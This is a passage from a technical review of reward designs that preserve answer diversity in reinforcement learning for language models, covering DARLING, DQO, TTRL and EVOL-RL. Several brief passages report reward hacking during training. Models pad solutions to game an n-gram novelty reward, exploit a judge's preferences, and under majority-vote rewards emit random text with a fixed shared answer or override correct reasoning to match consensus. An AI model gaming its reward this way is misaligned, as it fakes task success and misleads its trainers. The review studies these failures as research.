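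Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, counted the different approaches a model used to solve problems. They chose problems with at least three known approaches and had a language model sort correct solutions by approach. Sixteen correct solutions from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model used 2.30 approaches on average before GRPO and 1.79 after it. The usual measures still improved, with single-attempt accuracy rising from 15% to 28% and pass@32 from 60% to 64%. The loss of variety may affect pass@k only when $k$ is large. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which the untrained model overtook the trained one as the number of samples grew.

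### Four ways to measure difference

One common measure of variety can rank a group containing copies above a group that most people would call more varied. Suppose the distance between two answers is 0 if they are copies and 1 if they are unrelated. One group contains two copies of an answer and two copies of an unrelated answer. Another contains four different answers on related themes, with every pair at a distance of 0.6. The measure ranks the first group higher.

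| Measure | Two pairs of copies | Four different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mean distance to the nearest groupmate | 0 | 0.60 |
| Mean share of groupmates in other clusters | 0.67 | 1 |
| Determinant of the similarity matrix | 0 | 0.48 |

The *mean pairwise distance* usually relies on cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. If every embedding $e_i$ has length 1, the total over all pairs in a group of $K$ is

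$$\sum_{i<j}(1-e_i\cdot e_j)=\tfrac12\Big(K^2-\big\|\textstyle\sum_i e_i\big\|^2\Big).$$

The total depends only on the sum of the embeddings. That sum is zero both for two tight clusters pointing in opposite directions and for an even spread in all directions, so both get the maximum score. Albalak and colleagues cap the distance between two answers at 1, which removes the extra credit for pointing in opposite directions. The cap doesn't help in the example above because no distance there exceeds 1.

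The *distance to the nearest groupmate* identifies copies, and *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) uses it to detect local redundancy in sets of ideas. It is a poor measure of overall spread, because a group can consist of two loose clusters and still have no close neighbours.

*Clusters* replace graded distances with a yes-or-no judgment of whether two answers are equivalent. If the policy produces cluster $c$ with probability $p_c$, two samples fall in different clusters with probability $1-\sum_c p_c^2$, which is highest when all clusters are equally likely. Averaging is safe here because all clusters count as equally far apart. The difficulty is instead in classifying which answers are equivalent.

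The *determinant* treats the answers as vectors and measures the volume they span. It is calculated from a matrix $L$ whose entry in row $i$, column $j$ is the similarity of answers $i$ and $j$. For two answers with similarity $s$, the determinant is $1-s^2$, which is 1 for unrelated answers and 0 for copies. In a larger batch, a single pair of copies makes the determinant zero. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) applies both the determinant and the average distance to agents, using behaviour descriptors (features of a run) in place of text embeddings.

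### DARLING and clusters of equivalent answers

DARLING's reward is quality times the share of groupmates in other clusters, so among four answers A, A, B and C, each with a quality of 1, the two A's earn 2/3 and the others earn 1. The mean is 0.83, so each A has an advantage of −0.17 and B and C have +0.17. The update makes A less likely although nothing is wrong with it. (Subtracting the mean also weakens the incentive for variety, because a distinct answer raises its groupmates' rewards and with them the mean.)

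Multiplying quality by rarity also determines how much worse a rare output can be and still earn more than a common one. B earns more than A as long as its quality is above two thirds of A's. In a group of eight with seven copies of A, that threshold falls to one seventh.

Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 everyday prompts, with eight rollouts per prompt. They measured quality by win rates on AlpacaEval, a general chat benchmark, and on the creative-writing part of ArenaHard. They also counted distinct answers per prompt on NoveltyBench.

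| Model | Chat win rate | Creative-writing win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 31.9% | 7.1% | 5.28 |
| 8B, GRPO | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| 8B, DARLING | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |
| 70B, untrained | 44.6% | 17.7% | 2.95 |
| 70B, GRPO | 73.3% | 89.7% | 2.31 |
| 70B, DARLING | 80.4% | 91.2% | 4.26 |

Less of the gain in quality comes from rewarding variety than the table suggests, because DARLING also leaves out the division by the group's standard deviation, which the GRPO runs in the table kept. When Li and colleagues removed the division from GRPO too, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 52.6% on chat and 68.1% on creative writing. This reduced DARLING's lead from 6.4 points to 2.6 on chat and from 7.7 to 0.7 on creative writing.

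The gain in variety remains in this comparison, since GRPO without the division still gave only 2.28 distinct answers. The two changes work best together, as DARLING with the division gave 3.35. However, NoveltyBench is a favourable test for DARLING because Li and colleagues trained their classifier on the same human annotations as the benchmark's classifier.

Mathematics is a more independent test because a checker decides which answers are right. On four competition benchmarks, GRPO raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average single-attempt accuracy from 14.3% to 23.4%, while DARLING raised it to 26.9%. GRPO raised pass@128 from 50.2% to 53.4%, while DARLING raised it to 61.0%. For a 14-billion-parameter model, DARLING beat GRPO by 1.9 points in single-attempt accuracy and by 10.2 points in pass@128.

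Much of this is due to the classifier. Li and colleagues also tried rewarding the share of an answer's four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer in the group. On mathematics, this gave a pass@128 of 54.5%, barely above GRPO, and single-attempt accuracy fell to 22.5%. The model had learned to pad its solutions with text that changed the wording but not the mathematics.

### Rewarding rare strategies

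*Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) groups solutions by strategy. Two solutions of $x^2-5x+6=0$ that use the quadratic formula count as the same strategy even if one shows more steps, but factoring is a different strategy. A larger model from the same family as the model being trained reads all eight rollouts for a problem and sorts them into clusters. The trainer then divides each rollout's ordinary GRPO advantage by $f^\alpha$, where $f$ is the number of rollouts in its cluster and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, controls how much cluster size matters.

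Suppose three rollouts solve the equation by formula, one solves it by factoring, and four guess wrong. The GRPO advantages are +1 for each right answer and −1 for each wrong one. With $\alpha=1$, the weighting reduces each formula solution's advantage to 1/3 and leaves the factoring solution's at 1, so both strategies receive the same total credit. Unlike in DARLING, a common right answer never gets a negative advantage, because the weighting is applied after the baseline is subtracted and can't change the sign.

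The same rule applies to failures. Each of the four guesses gets −1/4, but a lone failure by an unusual method would get the full −1. The weighting therefore penalizes rare failures more than common ones, which seems to discourage exploration.

Hu and colleagues average pass@k over all $k$ up to a limit. With a limit of 64, their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored as follows.

| Benchmark | Untrained | GRPO | Uniqueness-aware |
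|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.131 | 0.116 | 0.160 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (mathematics) | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.138 |
| Olympiad physics | 0.212 | 0.228 | 0.236 |
| Medical cases | 0.555 | 0.560 | 0.564 |

The gain is clearest in mathematics and almost disappears on medical cases. With a limit of 256, the trained model only ties the untrained one on Humanity's Last Exam, at 0.291, though both beat GRPO's 0.273. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.217 on the same exam with this method, compared with 0.201 and 0.205 with two other methods designed to preserve exploration.

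The team also checked by hand which human solution methods appeared in 32 samples for each of 20 AIME problems. The trained model covered more methods than the untrained one on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem, it found all five known methods, while the untrained model found two. The comparison doesn't include a GRPO-trained model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the weighting.

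### The determinant and the city experiment

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, use the determinant in a method called DQO. For a group of $K$ answers with rewards $r_i$, it maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} r_i+\alpha\log\det(L+I),$$

along with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. The identity matrix $I$ is there for stability. Without it, two near-copies bring the determinant close to zero and its logarithm towards minus infinity.

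An answer's diversity credit is its marginal contribution to $\log\det(L+I)$. In the earlier example of A, A, B and C, if the three kinds are unrelated, the determinant of $L+I$ is 12. Removing one A leaves 8, so each A contributes $\log(12/8)=0.41$. Removing B or C leaves 6, so each contributes 0.69. With three copies of A, each would contribute 0.29, so adding $I$ leaves some credit even for repeats.

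Reducing the weight of the identity matrix from 1 to 0.1 penalizes near-copies more. On an instruction-following task, this raised the share of distinct four-word sequences from 0.69 to 0.96, but the quality score fell from 6.56 to 3.44. A weight of 0.5 gave more variety than the default with no loss of quality.

To compare the determinant with the average distance, Chen and colleagues trained models to recommend one city to visit and give a short reason, then sampled each model 100 times.

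| Training | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Quality only (GRPO) | Tokyo 97, New York 3 |
| Average pairwise distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 |
| Determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7, and seven other cities once each |

With the average distance, New Orleans and Asheville made up 85% of the answers, as the clustering argument predicts. Chen and colleagues attribute this to two widely separated clusters. Both cities are in the American South, so any large separation must come from how the embedding model represents the cities or the reasons given for them.

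The determinant produced eleven cities instead of four, but the three most common made up 86% of the answers. Two randomly chosen recommendations named different cities 71% of the time, compared with 62% under the average distance and 6% under GRPO. The experiment supports the determinant over the average, but the advantage is modest once the frequency of each city is taken into account, and the experiment covers only one prompt.

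On a wider range of tasks, DQO kept single-answer quality about the same and improved the best of ten answers. On grade-school mathematics, it scored 76.3 for one answer and 91.2 for the best of ten, compared with 76.8 and 87.9 for GRPO. A simpler bonus for randomness in word choice scored slightly higher there, at 77.0 and 92.6, but unlike DQO, it reduced quality on instruction-following. Calculating the determinant takes almost no compute for groups this small.

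### What a diversity reward preserves

A model can score well on a measure of difference without varying in the way its trainers want. Lee and colleagues tested DQO and two versions of DIVER, which rewards differences in wording or equations. They counted the different approaches in 16 correct solutions, as they had for GRPO.

| Training | Approaches, 3B model | Approaches, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
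| Untrained | 2.30 | 1.96 |
| GRPO | 1.79 | 1.76 |
| DQO | 1.85 | 1.51 |
| DIVER, wording | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| DIVER, equations | 1.88 | 1.57 |

None of the three restored the untrained model's variety of approaches, and on the larger model all three did worse than plain GRPO. They did preserve the surface variety they rewarded. The count of approaches relies on a language model's judgment, but that model disagreed with human labels on only 2 of the 64 pairs where the annotators agreed with each other, and the conclusions held with a judge from another company.

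Lee and colleagues trace the mismatch to the form of mathematical solutions. In the median problem, correct solutions shared 61% of their words whatever their approach, because they all restate the conditions and format the answer in the same way. Rewriting an equation such as $y=mx+b$ as $mx-y+b=0$ could push solutions with the same approach farther apart than solutions with different approaches. Rewarding the judge's count of approaches didn't solve the problem, because the model learned to exploit the judge's preferences.

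Different measures of diversity can rank the same models differently. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* includes a method that gives unlikely solutions extra reward. On grade-school problems, the model trained with this method produced solutions with the least varied wording, at 0.24 against 0.29 for GRPO and 0.45 for the untrained model. By embedding distance, its solutions were the most varied, at 0.100 against 0.016 for GRPO and 0.032 for the untrained model.

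### Adding, multiplying and gating

A trainer also has to combine difference with quality. For example, a poor but unusual answer might have a quality of 0.2 and a difference of 1, while a good but common one might have a quality of 0.8 and a difference of 0.3.

| Rule | Poor but unusual | Good but common |
|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Multiply | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| Add only if quality is at least 2/3 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

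Adding the diversity score to the quality score lets difference make up for poor quality. Multiplying the scores limits this, and an answer of zero quality gets no reward however unusual it is. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the choice mattered little. With both scores on the same scale, adding gave a chat win rate of 53.2% and 5.23 distinct answers, while multiplying gave 55.2% and 5.49. They preferred multiplying mainly because it needs no rescaling or weight tuning. DQO adds its diversity term, but the term is a logarithm, so the effect resembles multiplication.

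Multiplying quality by diversity goes wrong when quality scores can be negative. If two bad answers both have a quality of −2, a unique one with a diversity of 1 stays at −2, while one with a diversity of 2/3 gets −1.33, so the repeated mistake gets the higher reward. The average-distance method that Albalak and colleagues used as a comparison avoids this by first converting quality to a number between 0 and 1.

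*DRA-GRPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead divides each answer's reward by one plus its summed similarity to the other answers in its group. Suppose a group contains A, A, B and C, each with an original reward of 1, and A, B and C are unrelated. Each A then gets 1/2, a larger penalty for duplication than DARLING's, while B and C keep 1.

The method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 54.8% to 56.7% when used with standard GRPO, and from 56.0% to 58.2% with a version that omits the division by the standard deviation. These gains are fragile. Nearly all of the improvement over standard GRPO comes from two small contests, with 30 and 40 problems, where the model solved three more problems in total.

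A *quality gate* rewards an answer's difference from the others only when the answer is good enough. Yao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Aware Policy Optimization for Large Language Model Reasoning*, apply a diversity term only to positive samples, and report an average improvement of 3.5% on four mathematics benchmarks. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) instead applies a gate to the group. It rewards responses for lying far from the centre of their subgroup, but gives no such reward when the whole subgroup is too alike. This avoids rewarding trivial differences, but it also removes the incentive to differ when the model has already collapsed onto one answer.

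### Stories and images

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, define difference more specifically. A judge labels each story's genre, style and tone from fixed lists, and the reward is highest when the ten stories in a group are spread evenly across the labels. Another term rewards names that don't appear in the other stories. A story receives these rewards only if it passes at least two of three quality checks: following the prompt, being complete and leaving out commentary about itself. For stories that pass this gate, the terms are added together, so a varied story that fails one check can still outscore a conventional one that passes all three.

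On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, average diversity across the four features rose from 0.38 to 0.71 and average quality from 0.92 to 0.99. Human ratings are a better test because the training didn't reward them. Raters gave the sets of stories 3.87 out of 5 for diversity, compared with 2.82 for DQO's, and gave both about 4.0 for quality.

When cosine distance replaced the labelled features, the stories' embeddings were slightly farther apart (0.230 against 0.226), but their diversity score was only 0.49, and variety of style fell to less than half its level before reinforcement learning. The starting model also mattered, since a reward can only strengthen variety that appears in the samples. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos first trained their model on fiction to widen its range, and without that step the same rewards reached a diversity score of only 0.45.

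*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) multiplies an image's advantage by its distance from the nearest other image in a group of 24, but only when the advantage is positive. A good image that closely resembles another therefore gets little credit, while a bad image's penalty doesn't depend on how unusual it is. This avoids the heavier penalty that uniqueness-aware training gives to unusual failures.

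He and colleagues tested the method on prompts that specify objects, their number and their positions. GRPO lowered the average distance between images from 21.8 to 15.6. The team's other changes, mainly to the penalty for moving away from the original model, brought it to 20.0, and the diversity term raised it further to 25.0. All three trained models scored 0.95 on the task. On a separate task of drawing legible text, the diversity term raised the distance from 19.9 to 21.6, about the untrained model's level.

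### Variety from a hint or a mode

Another approach is to vary the answering model's input. Albalak and colleagues train a separate model to write a short hint for each prompt and keep the answering model frozen. A hint gets a higher reward when the answers it produces are good, differ from one another and from answers to other hints, and are far from a set of reference answers. The update reinforces hints that lead to varied answers without making any particular answer more likely.

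Out of 64 answers per prompt, this method gave an average of 22.8 that were novel, good and distinct from one another. When the team instead trained the answering model directly, with either DARLING's reward or the average-distance reward, the better result was 16.4. Hints trained with an 8-billion-parameter model multiplied the number of distinct answers from four commercial models by 4.5 to 10.

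*Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025) divides samples among modes, which are different ways of reasoning about a problem. It trains either a specialist model for each mode or one model that takes a short prefix naming the mode. When the training data has no mode labels, the method finds the modes by clustering examples according to the parameter changes they produce. Each mode can then converge on its own approach without displacing the others. The paper reports that mode-conditioning improves reinforcement learning and adds to the gains from methods that already reward diversity.

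## Rewards based on how common an answer is in the group

When answers can be counted, a group of rollouts gives an estimate of the policy's distribution over answers. If the policy gives an answer with probability $\pi(a)$, the expected share of the group with that answer, $\hat p(a)$, is $\pi(a)$. The estimate is rough. For an answer with probability one half, its standard error is 0.18 with eight rollouts and 0.06 with 64.

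A reward based on $\hat p$ can push the policy towards its most common answer, towards a uniform spread or towards a stated target. Suppose eight rollouts give answer A four times, B three times and C once. Subtracting the group mean from each reward gives the following advantages.

| Reward | A (4 of 8) | B (3 of 8) | C (1 of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for matching the majority, otherwise 0 | +0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
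| Uniform target minus $\hat p$ | −0.09 | +0.03 | +0.28 |
| Target of 60%, 10% and 30%, minus $\hat p$ | +0.13 | −0.24 | +0.21 |

### The majority answer as a label

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) trains a model on questions that have no answer key, including the test questions themselves. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have the model write 64 solutions to each question. A program extracts the final answers, and the most common one becomes the label. Each solution earns 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise, and GRPO then updates the model on 32 of the 64 solutions. They trained separately on each benchmark's questions and measured single-attempt accuracy before and after training.

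| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

Some of the gain probably comes from learning to finish and format an answer. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems, compared with 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, and the limit was 3,072. After training, it solved 71.2% of these problems, and its solutions averaged 624 tokens. It improved by only 17 percentage points on the hardest problems, and Zuo and colleagues conclude that the method fails when the model knows too little about the task.

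Majority reward can't add knowledge when each question is considered alone. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that it drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is right. But in one of Zuo and colleagues' runs, the trained model's accuracy on a single attempt ended more than 20 points above the original model's accuracy when voting over 16 attempts, so something learned on some questions must have helped with others.

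### Why wrong labels can do little harm

On AIME 2024, the majority label was right for only 37% of questions at the start of training, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Suppose the right answer is 7 and eight rollouts answer 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10. The label is wrongly set to 3, but six of the eight wrong answers still correctly get zero reward because they don't match it.

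Although 75% of the rewards are correct, the update reinforces a mistake, because the majority label gives each wrong answer of "3" an advantage of +1.73. With the true label, all eight rollouts would get a reward of zero, and the model would learn nothing from the question.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) gives a better explanation by looking at the whole batch of questions. All the questions update the same parameters, and in the paper's measurements, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore matters mainly if its gradient points in the same direction as those of the other wrong labels. A hundred errors of equal size add up to a hundred times the size of one if they share a direction, but only about ten times if their directions are unrelated.

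In a large batch, the part of the update that points away from the true-label update has a relative size of

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e}{s_g}\sqrt{\frac{\rho_e}{\rho_g}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of questions with wrong labels, $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of the errors and of the true-label gradients, and $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how well each kind aligns across questions. If the errors share no direction, $\rho_e$ is zero and the misdirection vanishes, however many labels are wrong.

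Wilson and colleagues compared the two updates on five models. After correction for sampling noise, the updates pointed in the same direction within the margin of error. The team also deliberately corrupted true labels, and flipping 20% of the rewards at random left the direction unchanged. When they instead flipped the same share by targeting the longest right answers and the shortest wrong ones, the cosine between the updates fell from 1 to 0.29. With 31% flipped this way, the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction.

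Majority reward should therefore work when a model's mistakes differ from question to question and fail when the model makes the same mistake on many questions. Even in the favourable case, true labels work better. Twenty training steps raised majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority labels and to 84.5% with true labels.

### When agreement rises and accuracy collapses

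*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used the same reward in longer runs, with 32 rollouts per question. On two sets of mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way reached the same peak accuracy as one trained on true labels. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, its accuracy at first kept up with that of the model trained on true labels, and peaked after 400 to 600 steps. Then the agreement reward jumped towards its maximum while accuracy on held-out tests collapsed, because the model was writing essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

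That behaviour is optimal under the reward, because when every rollout gives the same answer, every rollout matches the majority. A fixed answer is also easier to learn than mathematics. The behaviour is an extreme case of an error shared across questions. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a similar collapse, in which a model reasoned correctly and then gave "0" as its final answer to agree with the consensus. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), the only combination of model and subject that stayed stable under prolonged majority-vote training was a mathematics-specialised Qwen model trained on mathematics.

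Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 questions of AIME 2024. They suggest that the model soon settled on one answer per question, after which every group was unanimous and the updates stopped. With a large dataset, training keeps reaching questions on which the rollouts still disagree, so it keeps rewarding any general way of producing agreement.

They tried three remedies. Checking accuracy on a labelled 1% of the data showed when to stop training. Training on the easiest third of the questions, chosen by how strongly the original model's answers agreed, delayed the collapse and needed no labels. The third remedy was to take the majority labels from the original model once and keep them fixed. A rollout's reward then no longer depends on the other rollouts in its group, so the policy can't increase its reward by making its answers agree with one another. This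 kept training stable and gave similar accuracy.

However, Wilson and colleagues found that fixed labels, generated by the frozen starting model, were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but reproduced far less of the update that true labels would give. The two results are compatible if the model learns more per step from fresh labels but fixed labels are safer over a long training run.

### EVOL-RL: select by majority, reward different reasoning

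Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, keep the majority vote but add a reward for reasoning that differs from the other rollouts. Their method, EVOL-RL, gives each rollout a novelty score based on the embedding of its reasoning:

$$u_i = 1-\tfrac12(\bar s_i+m_i).$$

Here $\bar s_i$ is the rollout's average similarity to the rollouts on its own side of the vote, and $m_i$ is its similarity to the closest rollout on either side. The trainer rescales the scores on each side to run from 0 to 1, written $\tilde u_i$, and sets

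$$r_i=\begin{cases}0.5+0.5\,\tilde u_i & \text{if the answer matches the majority,}\\ -1+0.5\,\tilde u_i & \text{if it does not,}\\ -1 & \text{if there is no valid answer.}\end{cases}$$

The least novel majority answer still gets a reward of 0.5, while the most novel minority answer gets −0.5, so novelty can never outweigh the vote. Rewarding novelty also lets the model learn from unanimous groups, where TTRL's update is zero. Rewards in these groups range from 0.5 to 1, so repetitive reasoning gets a negative advantage even though its answer matches the majority.

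EVOL-RL also adds a bonus for randomness in word choice and loosens the limit on how much one update can raise the probability of a rare, successful rollout. Zhou and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the AIME 2024 questions without labels and also tested it on the 2025 questions. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@16.

| Training | AIME 2024 (trained on) | AIME 2025 (held out) |
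|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 / 32.4 | 5.5 / 30.0 |
| TTRL | 16.7 / 16.7 | 4.6 / 18.5 |
| EVOL-RL without novelty | 17.7 / 35.6 | 15.9 / 37.4 |
| EVOL-RL | 20.6 / 40.9 | 17.1 / 42.0 |

After TTRL, the model solved one sixth of the 2024 questions, whether it had one attempt at each or 16. It had in effect settled on a single answer to each question. The original model could solve almost a third of them with 16 attempts at each.

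Most of the improvement over TTRL in this table remains without the novelty reward, so it must come from the two supporting changes. The novelty reward mattered more when the model was trained on MATH-500, where removing it reduced pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 43.2% to 27.0%, about the same as TTRL's 28.0%. Across two model sizes, three training sets and five benchmarks, the full method beat TTRL by an average of 5.3 points in pass@1 and 11.8 points in pass@16.

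### Rewarding answers that are too rare

For many prompts, several answers are equally good and the trainer wants all of them. GAPO, a method that Anschel and colleagues introduced in 2025, rewards valid answers that are under-represented in the group. If there are $m$ valid answers, the frequency part of its reward, up to a constant, is

$$r_i=\frac1m-\hat p(a_i).$$

With five valid answers, an answer that makes up half the group gets a reward of −0.3, and one that makes up a tenth gets +0.1. When all the rollouts are valid, this reward differs only by a constant from the penalty for repeats in the earlier city example, so subtracting the group mean gives the same advantages.

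Some tasks call for answers in unequal proportions. A model that simulates survey respondents, for example, should give each answer as often as real respondents do. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Sample What You Say* that models can state a distribution correctly and still fail to sample from it. When they asked a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, it gave heads a probability of 67.8%.

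Their reward compares the target probability $q$ of a rollout's answer with the answer's share among the other rollouts only:

$$r_i=2\big(q(a_i)-\hat p_{-i}(a_i)\big).$$

Before GRPO subtracts the group mean, the expected update follows the gradient that reduces the squared distance between the model's distribution $\pi$ and the target $q$, $\sum_a(\pi(a)-q(a))^2$.

### Why an output should not count itself

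Suppose a coin should land heads 90% of the time, and the model already produces heads that often. If a given rollout in a group of four is tails, each of the other three is tails with a probability of 10%, so the expected share of tails, counting that rollout, is $(1+0.3)/4=0.325$. If the given rollout is heads, the expected share of heads is $(1+2.7)/4=0.925$.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
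| Target | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Expected share, counting itself | 0.925 | 0.325 |
| Average reward, counting itself | −0.05 | −0.45 |
| Expected share, leaving itself out | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Average reward, leaving itself out | 0 | 0 |

The self-count makes tails look far too common and heads only slightly too common. The reward is meant to preserve rare answers, but it penalises tails for having appeared, so training makes tails rarer even though the model was already sampling correctly. In general, the self-count overstates an answer's frequency by $(1-\pi(a))/K$ on average, which is largest for rare answers.

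Even when a rollout is excluded from the count used for its own reward, GRPO's group mean brings back some of this bias, because the rollout still affects the other rollouts' rewards. Arabi and colleagues show that, in a group of $K$ rollouts, the remaining push towards common answers has a weight of $1/K$, compared with $2(K-1)/K^2$ when each rollout counts itself. These weights are 0.125 and 0.219 for groups of eight, and 0.016 and 0.031 for the groups of 64 that they used, so their training settles only slightly away from the target.

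They trained the Qwen model on standard families of distributions, such as biased coins and Poisson counts. They measured error as the share of probability in the wrong place, minus the error a perfect sampler would show by chance. On the training targets, excluding one family with many rare outcomes, the error fell from 0.477 to 0.101. On five families not seen in training, it fell from 0.589 to 0.376. Supervised training on the exact probabilities reached 0.406 on the unseen families, but it lowered the model's score on an instruction-following test from 51% to 28%. The leave-one-out reward left that score about the same, and the reward also worked on survey questions from GlobalOpinionQA.

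The size of the gap between target and frequency matters as well as its sign. A version that gave rewards of only +1 or −1 did about as well on most families, but on the one with many rare outcomes, its error, measured without the correction for chance, ended at 0.60 instead of 0.10. If an answer should appear once in a thousand samples, a single appearance among 63 groupmates makes it look too common, and no appearance makes it look too rare. The signs would be the same if the target were one in a hundred.

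### Which measure of mismatch to use

*MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) uses four measures of the distance between how often each answer appears in the group and its target frequency, and derives a reward from each measure.

| Measure | Reward | Appears once | Appears 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | $q-\hat p$ | 0.14 | −0.30 |
| Forward KL divergence | $q/\hat p-1$ | 2.20 | −0.60 |
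| Reverse KL divergence | $\log q-\log\hat p$ | 1.16 | −0.92 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | $\tfrac12\log\frac{q+\hat p}{2\hat p}$ | 0.37 | −0.18 |

With a uniform target, the squared-distance reward is GAPO's frequency term. It never exceeds $q$ for a rare answer, while the forward-KL reward keeps growing as the answer becomes rarer. All four versions include the rollout being scored when they count answers.

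The team first tested the rewards on prompts with five equally correct answers, such as naming an ocean. On held-out prompts, forward KL matched the target most closely in all 16 combinations of prompt form, target and measure of error, and squared distance did worst in 14. They then added a reward for correct answers and trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve mathematics problems in five human languages and programming problems in five programming languages. Training for correctness alone had made the model concentrate on Chinese for one set of mathematics problems, Spanish for another and Python for programming.

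All four rewards came close to an equal mix of languages on both mathematics sets. A target that excluded two languages and split the rest equally was harder to match. The table gives the median Jensen–Shannon divergence from that target, where 0 is a perfect match, and the range of median accuracies across the four rewards and both targets.

| Problems | Squared distance | Reverse KL | Accuracy | Accuracy, correctness only |
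|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 0.022 | 0.006 | 80.2–84.0% | 86.7% |
| Competition mathematics | 0.029 | 0.007 | 38.1–45.4% | 46.7% |
| Programming | 0.095 | 0.006 | 31.7–35.2% | 37.9% |

The evidence against squared distance is fairly strong for uneven targets, but the best alternative changed from forward to reverse KL between the experiments, and Kulkarni and colleagues couldn't isolate the reason. Some of the loss in accuracy comes from the targets themselves; for example, the programming target excludes Python and C++, the model's strongest languages.

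### What consensus supplies and what it destroys

Suppose five of eight rollouts give the right answer to a mathematics problem and the other three each give a different wrong answer. A majority reward gives the right answer an advantage of +0.38. A reward that favours rare answers gives it −0.19 and each wrong answer +0.31. Agreement is evidence of correctness here because the correct rollouts all give the same answer, while the mistaken ones differ. Without labels, it may be the only evidence available. Frequency targets don't provide this evidence, so someone must specify which answers are valid or supply a separate reward for correctness.

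If the prompt asks for a city, however, majority reward trains a model that slightly prefers Paris to always answer Paris. On problems with one right answer, it can eliminate the correct minority answers needed to fix a wrong majority. Zhou and colleagues measured how often at least one rollout was right on questions where the majority was wrong. Between training steps 40 and 105, this share fell from 45.1% to 38.3% under TTRL and rose from 45.3% to 55.5% under EVOL-RL. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) limits the damage by accepting a majority answer as a label only when the consensus is strong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses external tools to check answers that would otherwise be rewarded only for being common.

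Training on true labels also reduces variety, so consensus causes only part of the narrowing. After ten steps on difficult mathematics problems, Wilson and colleagues measured a pass@64 of 86.2% with majority labels and 85.5% with true ones. The damage specific to majority labels seems to build up over longer runs.

Rewarding rare answers doesn't guarantee that the policy will keep producing them either. In some of Kulkarni and colleagues' runs, a language that the target required fell below 2% of outputs. Once every rollout in a group uses the same language, the frequency reward has no effect, and the missing language can return only if the policy happens to sample it again.

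## Dividing credit for a set among its members

Variety and the presence of at least one correct solution are properties of a set of answers. But a policy update gives each answer its own advantage, so the trainer must decide how much of the set's score to credit to each one. Giving every answer the full score fails under GRPO. If one of eight rollouts solves a problem and all eight receive a reward of 1, the group mean is also 1 and every advantage is zero.

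Rewarding answers for differing from the group partly solves the problem of dividing credit, because a distinct answer earns more than a repeated one. But a distinct answer also raises the rewards of the others in its group, which raises the mean that GRPO subtracts from the distinct answer's own reward. Gao and colleagues calculated this effect for any reward that treats all of an output's groupmates alike.

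### The alpha identity

Suppose the trainer samples $K$ rollouts $y_1,\dots,y_K$ independently, and the reward $r_k$ can depend on the whole group. The natural objective is the expected mean reward, $J=\mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac1K\sum_k r_k\big]$. Two quantities describe what an output $y$ does when it takes place $k$ in an otherwise random group. By symmetry, they are the same for every $k$:

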